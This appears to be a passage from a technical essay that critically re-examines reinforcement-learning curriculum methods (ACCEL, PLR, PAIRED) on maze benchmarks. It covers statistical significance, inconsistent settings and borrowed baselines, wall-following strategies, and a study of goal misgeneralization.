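t = (0.97 − 0.55) / √(0.03² + 0.23²) = 0.42 / 0.232 = 1.81

How large t has to be depends on the degrees of freedom, which reflect the amount of data behind the standard errors. With five students per method,

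degrees of freedom = (0.03² + 0.23²)² / (0.03⁴/4 + 0.23⁴/4) ≈ 4.1

With 4.1 degrees of freedom, t must exceed about 2.7 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A value of 1.81 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.14, so if the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear in about one experiment out of seven.

The test also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, but these cluster at 0 and 1. Fisher's exact test avoids that assumption by comparing counts of successes. If the student with 0.75 counts as a success, all five ACCEL students and three of the five PLR⊥ students learned the maze. The test then gives a p-value of 0.44, which makes the evidence look even weaker.

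The average over all twelve mazes gives a much clearer result. ACCEL scores 0.88 ± 0.04 and PLR⊥ scores 0.71 ± 0.04, so t is about 3.0, and Parker-Holder and colleagues mark the difference as significant. Averaging helps because a student that scores low on one maze by chance may score high on another, so the mean of twelve noisy results can be fairly precise.

Averaging over mazes reduces the standard error more if a student's results on different mazes are independent. For PLR⊥, the twelve standard errors combine to 0.04 if the results are independent and 0.12 if they are perfectly correlated. The paper's standard errors of the mean appear to be calculated as if results were independent, because treating each method's 60 scores (five students on twelve mazes) as separate measurements reproduces the published values for DR, PLR⊥ and both versions of ACCEL.

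A student's results in different mazes are unlikely to be fully independent, because a student that has learned to follow walls can use that skill in many mazes. For DR at 10,000 updates, the 2025 paper reports a standard error of 0.05 for the mean, while independent mazes would give 0.026. For DR in 2026, the figures are 0.05 and 0.034. The published errors are not always so much larger, but they suggest that students that do well in one maze tend to do well in others.

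Suppose the true standard errors in 2022 were 1.5 times what independent mazes would give. ACCEL's lead over PLR⊥ would then have a t of about 2.2 and a p-value of about 0.06, just short of significance. Its lead over DR would still have a t of about 3.1. The evidence that ACCEL beat random levels is therefore solid, but its lead over PLR⊥ is closer to borderline. Publishing each student's average over the twelve mazes would settle the question, because the five averages for each method are independent.

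The statistical significance also applies only to these twelve mazes. It supports the prediction that newly trained ACCEL students would do better on the same layouts, but doesn't show how they would do on other mazes.

### Different settings under the same name

"PLR⊥" refers to several methods, since it scored levels by MaxMC in 2021 but by positive value loss in 2022 and 2025. When Mead and colleagues switched PLR from MaxMC to positive value loss, its result on Labyrinth rose from 0.45 to 0.71, while its overall mean fell to about that of DR. Conclusions about replay from a paper that tested only one level-scoring method could therefore depend on which one it used.

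Other settings changed between 2022 and 2026:

| Setting | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes running at once | 32 | 256 |
| Steps in each maze per update | 256 | 512 |
| Steps per update | 8,192 | 131,072 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.0005, falling during training |
| Levels in the replay buffer | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Replay temperature β | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Edits per level in ACCEL | 5 | 20 |

The temperature β alone changes replay considerably. With β at 0.3, the top-ranked level in a buffer of 4,000 gets about 87% of score-based replays, compared with about 10% with β at 1.0 and a buffer of 8,000. The later students also choose among only the three useful actions instead of all seven.

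The size of the student's view is harder to establish. It was 5×5 in 2020 and again in 2026. The 2022 paper gives 147 numbers per observation, which matches the 7×7 patch of 2021. *TRACED* ran its baselines with the same code as those two papers and lists the number of parallel mazes as its only change from ACCEL's setup. Its main text also gives 147 numbers, but its appendix describes a 5×5 view, which would give 75. Either the appendix is wrong or the published figure of 147 does not match the code.

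The difference in view size could affect scores. A student with a 7×7 view sees six cells ahead and three to each side, instead of four and two, so it can spot some dead ends earlier and needs to remember less. But no paper in the table compares the same method with both views, so we can't tell how much of the variation in scores comes from view size.

Scores can differ widely even when these settings appear equal. In the 2022 ablation by Parker-Holder and colleagues, ACCEL averaged 0.79 on eleven layouts after 10,000 updates. Cho and colleagues later tested ACCEL using the same code and number of updates, with 32 mazes at once, and it averaged only 0.54 on the same layouts.

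The number of students probably explains part of the gap. The later experiment also measured ACCEL earlier in training, at 5,000 updates, where it scored 0.33 ± 0.33 on Maze. By the rule above, only one student scored anything, and since its solve rate can't exceed 1, there were at most three students. The 2022 version also drew new random levels half as often. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the 0.25 gap on its own.

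### PAIRED's borrowed scores

Researchers sometimes copy baseline results from an earlier paper to save computing time. The 2022 paper did this for PAIRED and minimax, and credits the 250-million-step results to Jiang and colleagues. But its PAIRED figures do not match the table in the 2021 paper, where PAIRED was run with 25 walls.

| Layout | PAIRED in the 2021 table | PAIRED in the 2022 table |
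|---|---|---|
| SixteenRooms | 0.7 | 0.63 |
| SixteenRooms2 | 0.0 | 0.53 |
| Labyrinth | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| Labyrinth2 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| LargeCorridor | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Maze | 0.0 | 0.02 |
| Maze2 | 0.1 | 0.37 |
| PerfectMaze | 0.0 | 0.32 |
| Mean of these eight | 0.20 | 0.37 |

The 2021 table is labelled "returns" and the 2022 table "solve rates", but this difference can't explain the gap. Each success earns at most 1, so the average return of a group of students can never exceed their solve rate. On SixteenRooms, however, the supposed return, 0.7, is higher than the solve rate, 0.63.

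The gap on SixteenRooms2 is also far too large to be explained by the difference between return and solve rate. A return that rounds to 0.0 is below 0.05. If the students solved the maze 53% of the time, each success would have earned less than 0.1 on average and taken more than 225 of the 250 steps, which is implausible in these rooms.

A different wall budget is a more likely explanation. The 2022 figures may come from the PAIRED students in the 50-wall experiment of 2021. That would fit the higher scores on PerfectMaze and Maze2. It would also fit Mediratta and colleagues' rerun with 25 walls, which nearly reproduced the average in the 2021 table. But the 50-wall results are available only as plots, so the source of the 2022 figures is unconfirmed.

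The discrepancy is too small to overturn ACCEL's lead over PAIRED, but it affects the comparison of PAIRED with DR. In the 2022 table the two methods differ in wall budget, number of updates and possibly number of students, so their scores of 0.39 and 0.62 are weak evidence of which teacher is better. The 2021 experiments are much better evidence because they used the same number of walls and steps for both methods.

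### Choosing settings on the test mazes

The 2021 and 2022 papers chose their settings using SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze, which are also test mazes. The students never trained on these three mazes, so the results still measure transfer, but the researchers favoured settings that work on them, and they make up a quarter or more of the test.

This kind of tuning is also unreliable with few students. Jiang and colleagues trained three students for each setting, and their options for PLR allow 24 combinations. Suppose all 24 were equally good, and every student had an independent 50% chance of learning each of the three mazes. Each combination would then be judged on nine 50/50 outcomes. The highest-scoring combination would score about 81% on average, although its true solve rate was 50%.

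If the researchers train new students for the final test, that lucky 81% doesn't carry over into the published results, because the new students would average 50%, like all the others. The results would still include any real advantage the settings have on those three mazes, but this seems small in practice, since the 2021 and 2022 rankings barely change when those mazes are excluded.

*TRACED* shows how little we can learn about a setting from a single student. Cho and colleagues tried three values for each of the two weights in their level score and settled on 1 for both. They then trained one student with each of several nearby combinations and tested it on all twelve mazes. Raising the weight on prediction error to 1.25 gave a mean of 0.45. Also lowering the other weight to 0.75 gave 0.67. The chosen setting averaged 0.70 over several students. The weights may account for these differences,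 but two students trained with identical settings can differ by as much.

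## What the mazes test

Successful students in both the PLR⊥ and ACCEL experiments roughly followed one wall. Jiang and colleagues report that PLR⊥ students followed the right-hand wall, while *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* reports that ACCEL students followed the left-hand one. Neither paper gives a figure for how closely the students followed the wall. The choice of side is presumably an accident of training, since random levels have no bias toward left or right.

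Following a wall is an old and very simple way to search a maze. If the best students mostly do this, their solve rates depend on which mazes wall following can solve and how hard it is to learn.

### The one-hand rule

The right-hand version takes three instructions, which the student repeats at every step:

1. If the cell on the right is open and the last action was not a right turn, turn right.
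2. Otherwise, if the cell in front is open, move forward.
3. Otherwise, turn left.

In a corridor with a wall on the right, the student walks straight ahead. At an opening on the right, it turns and goes in. At a dead end, it turns left twice and walks out with the opposite wall on its right. The left-hand version swaps left and right.

The student's view includes the cells beside it as well as those in front, so it can see everything it needs. It has to remember only whether it has just turned right. Without that memory, a student that turned right into a side passage would find the corridor it came from open on its right, turn again and keep spinning on the spot. The LSTM in the 2021 students has 256 units, far more than this requires. A student with no memory could also get by if it sometimes turned and sometimes moved forward in such places, though it would waste steps.

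On open ground, a student following these instructions would circle a block of four cells forever, because it has no wall on its right. It first has to walk to a wall, and then it should turn right only where the wall it was following has ended. This problem never occurs in mazes with passages one cell wide, because a student that enters a side passage immediately has a wall on either side.

### Where the rule works

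A student that follows a wall goes all the way around that wall and any walls connected to it. Walls that touch only at a corner count as connected, because the student can't move diagonally between them.

A perfect maze has no loops, so all its walls are joined to the outer wall. A separate piece of wall would have a loop around it. The student's tour therefore passes through every open cell, including the goal. *Evolving Curricula* makes the same restriction when it describes the left-hand rule as a method for "single-component mazes".

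The wall-following rule can fail when some walls form islands. A student that starts beside an island may circle it indefinitely. If it follows the outer wall instead, it may never enter a passage inside an island. It can still succeed if the goal lies along the wall it is following, or if it sees the goal from there and leaves the wall.

To search a maze with islands reliably, a student would have to recognise places it had already visited, which requires much more memory than the one-hand rule.

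### A 51×51 maze step by step

The largest mazes on which ACCEL's students did well are 51×51 perfect mazes, which they solved 53% of the time. The outer wall leaves 49×49 cells inside, with a room on every second row and column, for a total of 25 × 25 = 625 rooms. Connecting them without loops takes 624 passages.

A full tour crosses each passage twice, once in each direction, and each crossing takes two forward moves:

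forward moves: 624 × 2 × 2 = 2,496

The student arrives in a room 624 × 2 = 1,248 times and turns at most twice before leaving:

turns: at most 1,248 × 2 = 2,496

The total is at most 4,992 steps and the limit is more than 5,000, so a strict wall-follower would solve every one of these mazes without a map.

The true margin is larger, because a student can't turn twice on every arrival. Over the whole tour, the student makes two turns at each dead end, corner or T-junction, four at each crossroads, and none in a room with two opposite openings. A maze with 625 rooms can have at most 207 crossroads, since each one adds at least two dead ends elsewhere. The tour therefore has at most 2 × 625 + 2 × 207 = 1,664 turns and takes at most 4,160 steps.

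ACCEL's 53% is thus much higher than the other methods' scores, but much lower than what a few lines of code can achieve. Some students may not have learned the rule, and others may have followed it imperfectly, which can make them fail even though all the walls are joined. If a student misses a turning and the goal is in the branch it skipped, it won't pass that branch again until it has gone round nearly the whole maze, and by then it will usually have run out of steps.

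A student can explore all of a perfect maze, whatever its size, by following the walls, without remembering where it is. Parker-Holder and colleagues write that a student in the 101×101 maze must memorize its current location at all times to be sure of exploring every corner, but that would be true of a large maze with islands.

The 51×51 result is therefore evidence that the student can keep following walls for thousands of steps, but only weak evidence that it has spatial memory. To test memory, researchers could remove a few walls from each large maze, which would create islands and put some goals where a strict wall-follower never goes. They could also compare students that know their position with students that don't. The *AMaze* documentation lists a setting, off by default, that adds the student's coordinates to its view.

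### Labyrinth, Maze and SixteenRooms

These three fixed layouts suit the rule to different degrees.

**Labyrinth.** A spiral corridor has no branches, so following either the left or the right wall leads to the centre. A spiral that fills the 13×13 area has 97 open cells, and walking it from end to end takes 96 forward moves and 12 turns, well within 250 steps. The choice of wall would matter only if an open lane ran all the way round the outside of the spiral, because a student following the outer wall would then circle the spiral without entering it.

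**Maze.** The passages fork and never rejoin, so the rule always reaches the goal eventually. The step limit is a greater obstacle here than in the 51×51 maze. A tree maze that fills the 13×13 area has 49 rooms and 48 passages. By the same calculation, a full tour takes 192 forward moves and up to 128 turns, which could exceed the limit of 250 steps.

The left-hand tour covers the same circuit in the opposite direction. If one direction is the long way to the goal, the other is the short way, so a fixed maze can favour students that happen to follow one side. This may partly explain why some students nearly always solve a layout and others nearly never do, although nobody has tested this. Labyrinth2 would not reveal such a bias, because rotating a maze doesn't change which hand is quicker. Flipping a maze does change which hand is quicker, and the 2026 test set of Mead and colleagues includes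 a flipped Labyrinth.

**SixteenRooms.** If every pair of neighbouring rooms has a doorway, the dividing walls form nine separate islands, one around each point where they cross. A student following the outer wall passes through the twelve outer rooms but never enters the four in the middle, so wall-following alone doesn't guarantee success. The student hardly needs it, though, because the rooms are only two or three cells across and most of a room is usually visible from the doorway.

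Results on SixteenRooms2, which has fewer open doorways than SixteenRooms, give some indication of whether students strictly follow walls. Blocking a doorway joins walls together, which makes the maze safer for a wall-follower but harder for a student that wanders from room to room. In 2022, solve rates for students trained on random levels or with PLR⊥ fell from about 90% on SixteenRooms to about 50% on SixteenRooms2. Most of these students were probably not strict wall-followers, though a longer route to the goal could also have lowered their scores.

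### The distance from training

The table compares typical training levels with three kinds of test layout, all on 13×13 cells.

| Level | Walls | Share of the area | Are all walls joined to the outer wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, budget of 25 | about 23 | 14% | almost never |
| Random, 0 to 60 walls | 30 on average, 60 at most | 18% on average | rarely |
| Random, budget of 50 | about 43 | 25% | almost never |
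| Sixteen rooms, all doorways | about 45 | 27% | no |
| Perfect maze | 72 | 43% | yes |
| Spiral corridor | 72 | 43% | yes, if its wall meets the outer wall |

A perfect maze is about three times as dense in walls as a level from the 25-wall experiments. As the last column shows, training levels have many islands, where a strict wall-follower can get stuck, while the hardest test layouts have few or none. In this respect, the test mazes are easier than the training levels for a student that has learned to follow walls.

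Dennis and colleagues suggested that small parts of such a layout look familiar to the student, but whether they do depends on how much of its view the student uses. From inside a room of a large perfect maze, a 7×7 view contains 12 cells that are always walls and 12 that are always open, in a regular pattern. If the walls of a 50-budget level fell independently, a patch around an open cell would have about a 1 in 350 million chance of matching that pattern, so a student could finish training without ever seeing a match.

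The one-hand rule uses only the cells to the student's right and in front. The rarest combination is a wall in both, which requires a left turn. Away from the outer wall, this occurs at about 2% of positions in levels with 23 walls and 6% in levels with 43, so a student meets it many times in every training batch. A policy that attends to the nearest cells has seen almost every situation in the test mazes during training, while one that relies on the whole view has seen almost none of them.

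This may explain how a student can transfer to a maze with 11 times the area of its training grid. The larger maze has more junctions, but none requires a new kind of decision. The student still has to ignore much of what it sees and keep applying the same response, and its network does not guarantee that it will learn to do so.

Wall-following also works better in random levels than their islands might suggest. In an empty room, one trip round the outer wall takes 48 moves and a few turns. With a 7×7 view, the student sees 144 of the 169 cells, missing only a 5×5 block in the middle. Following the wall is therefore an efficient way to search a sparse level, as long as the student leaves the wall when it sees the goal. A student could learn to follow walls in these levels and then depend on it in a denser maze.

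### Why the rule is hard to learn

A programmer can write the one-hand rule in a few minutes, but the student has to learn it from a reward that it gets only at the goal, without any instruction about walls.

An untrained student could hardly start learning in Labyrinth. An agent that moves at random along a corridor keeps undoing its progress, so it takes thousands of moves on average to get from one end of a 96-move spiral to the other. Episodes last only 250 steps, so the student would almost never reach the goal. Every failed attempt earns the same reward of zero, so the student has to learn the skill in easier mazes.

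Long routes also weaken the link between a good decision and its reward. When PPO estimates the advantage of an action, each additional step multiplies the weight of later prediction errors by 0.995 × 0.95, or about 0.945. An error 20 steps later has about a third of its full weight, and one 100 steps later has less than half a percent. The value function therefore needs many updates to learn to predict success from positions far from the goal. Until it does, PPO rates a correct turn near the start of a spiral no higher than a wrong one.

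The narrow view also makes the mazes harder, because a student turning back from a dead end can't see that the rest of the maze lies in the other direction. Walking straight towards the goal is a good policy in most sparse levels, but a student that has learned this policy has to abandon it whenever a wall is in the way.

These difficulties are a good reason to keep using the mazes. In the 25-wall experiments, PLR⊥ did much better than random levels on Maze, which suggests that the choice of training levels affected whether students learned to search systematically. Because the solution is simple, researchers can calculate what a competent student would do and compare it with what the trained student does.

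A scripted wall-follower would be a useful baseline in the results tables. It requires no training, and its score on each layout would show how much a student could earn by wall-following alone. A student that beat it on mazes with islands would have learned more than wall-following.

### What stays the same

The training mazes differ in the positions of the walls, the goal and the student's start. Almost everything else is constant, and it stays the same in the test mazes. In *AMaze*'s code, each test layout is a variant of the training maze, with the same actions and the same kind of observation.

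| Feature | Training levels | Held-out mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Walls, goal and start | change from level to level | new arrangements |
| Size | 15×15, including the outer wall | usually similar, up to 101×101 |
| Step limit | 250 | longer in the largest mazes |
| Object to find | one goal square | the same |
| Reward | given only for reaching the goal, more for arriving sooner | the same |
| Movement | turn left, turn right, forward | the same |
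| What the student sees | a small patch in front of it | the same |

A high solve rate is therefore evidence that the student can handle new arrangements of familiar parts. It doesn't show how the student would cope with a door, a moving obstacle or a floor where it sometimes slips. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods can't be expected to transfer if the features that vary in training don't match the target setting well enough, and that choosing those features can be difficult.

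Designers decide which levels are possible before any teachers are compared, and PLR⊥ and ACCEL can search for difficult levels only among those. In the mazes, the designers' choice happens to suit the test closely, since walls vary in training and the test layouts are hard because of their walls.

### When the task varies as well

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* notes that earlier UED research varied the levels but kept the task fixed. Its method, ATLAS (Aligning Tasks and Levels for Autocurricula of Specifications), varies both. A task is a chain of one to five instructions, such as going to a ball and then to a red square. Other tasks involve opening doors, picking things up or placing one object next to another. The levels are MiniGrid worlds with up to six rooms. The student receives a description of its task and a 5×5 view.

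A student can't solve these problems just by covering the whole level. In one of the 150 hand-designed test problems, it has to go to a square other than the one behind a locked blue door, because unlocking that door makes the task impossible. In another, it has to carry keys to get through locked doors, although the instructions never mention keys. A student that follows a wall might reach every object but still not know which ones to use, or in what order.

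Domain randomization works badly when tasks and levels are drawn separately. Many pairs make no sense, such as an instruction to open a red door in a level with no doors, and only 2.7% were solvable. Students trained this way solved almost none of the problems in a large random sample. PLR⊥ and ACCEL did far better, because impossible pairs have no regret and gradually disappeared from their buffers. Late in training, nearly all the buffered pairs were solvable.

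A second experiment tested how much of this advantage came from removing impossible problems. When the researchers drew tasks using only objects present in the level, 83.4% of the pairs were solvable. Domain randomization then matched the other methods, with a solve rate of about 92% on the hand-designed problems. PLR⊥ and ACCEL gained only one to three percentage points over their earlier results.

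The same thing happened in the plain mazes in 2021, when random levels with 50 walls nearly matched replay. In both cases, a better random generator removed most of the need for a clever teacher. But a better generator is harder to build when tasks vary. Checking that a chain of instructions with keys and locked doors can be completed may require solving the whole problem, which is much more work than finding a route through a maze. A regret score can help filter out impossible tasks without a solver.

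Harder tasks also lowered PLR⊥'s scores. When the chains could branch, giving the student several ways to complete a task, PLR⊥ remained well ahead of domain randomization, but solve rates on the hand-designed problems fell by about 35%. All these students had practised on varied tasks; training only to reach a goal square would give a student no incentive to respond to instructions.

### Which goal the student has learned

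Even when the task is fixed, reaching the goal in a new layout doesn't show that the student has learned the intended goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was nearly always in the top left corner. Going to the corner earns the same reward as going to the cheese on most of those levels, so a mouse can learn the wrong goal and still score well. With domain randomization, the mouse kept heading for the corner in mazes with the cheese elsewhere unless about 10% of its training levels were like that. PLR⊥ and ACCEL needed 1% or less, because a mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret on the rare levels that reveal the mistake, and the teacher replays them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to minimax regret can't make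 this mistake badly on any mixture of the possible levels, provided that it can see the whole level. In practice, the methods failed when revealing levels were too rare, and in a harder task with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization when it had to estimate regret from the student's own results. The standard mazes have no revealing levels of this kind, because the goal square is the only object in them, in both training and testing. A student that looks for that square would get the same solve rate as one that looks for anything other than wall or floor. Adding a second, worthless object to a maze could distinguish the two students.
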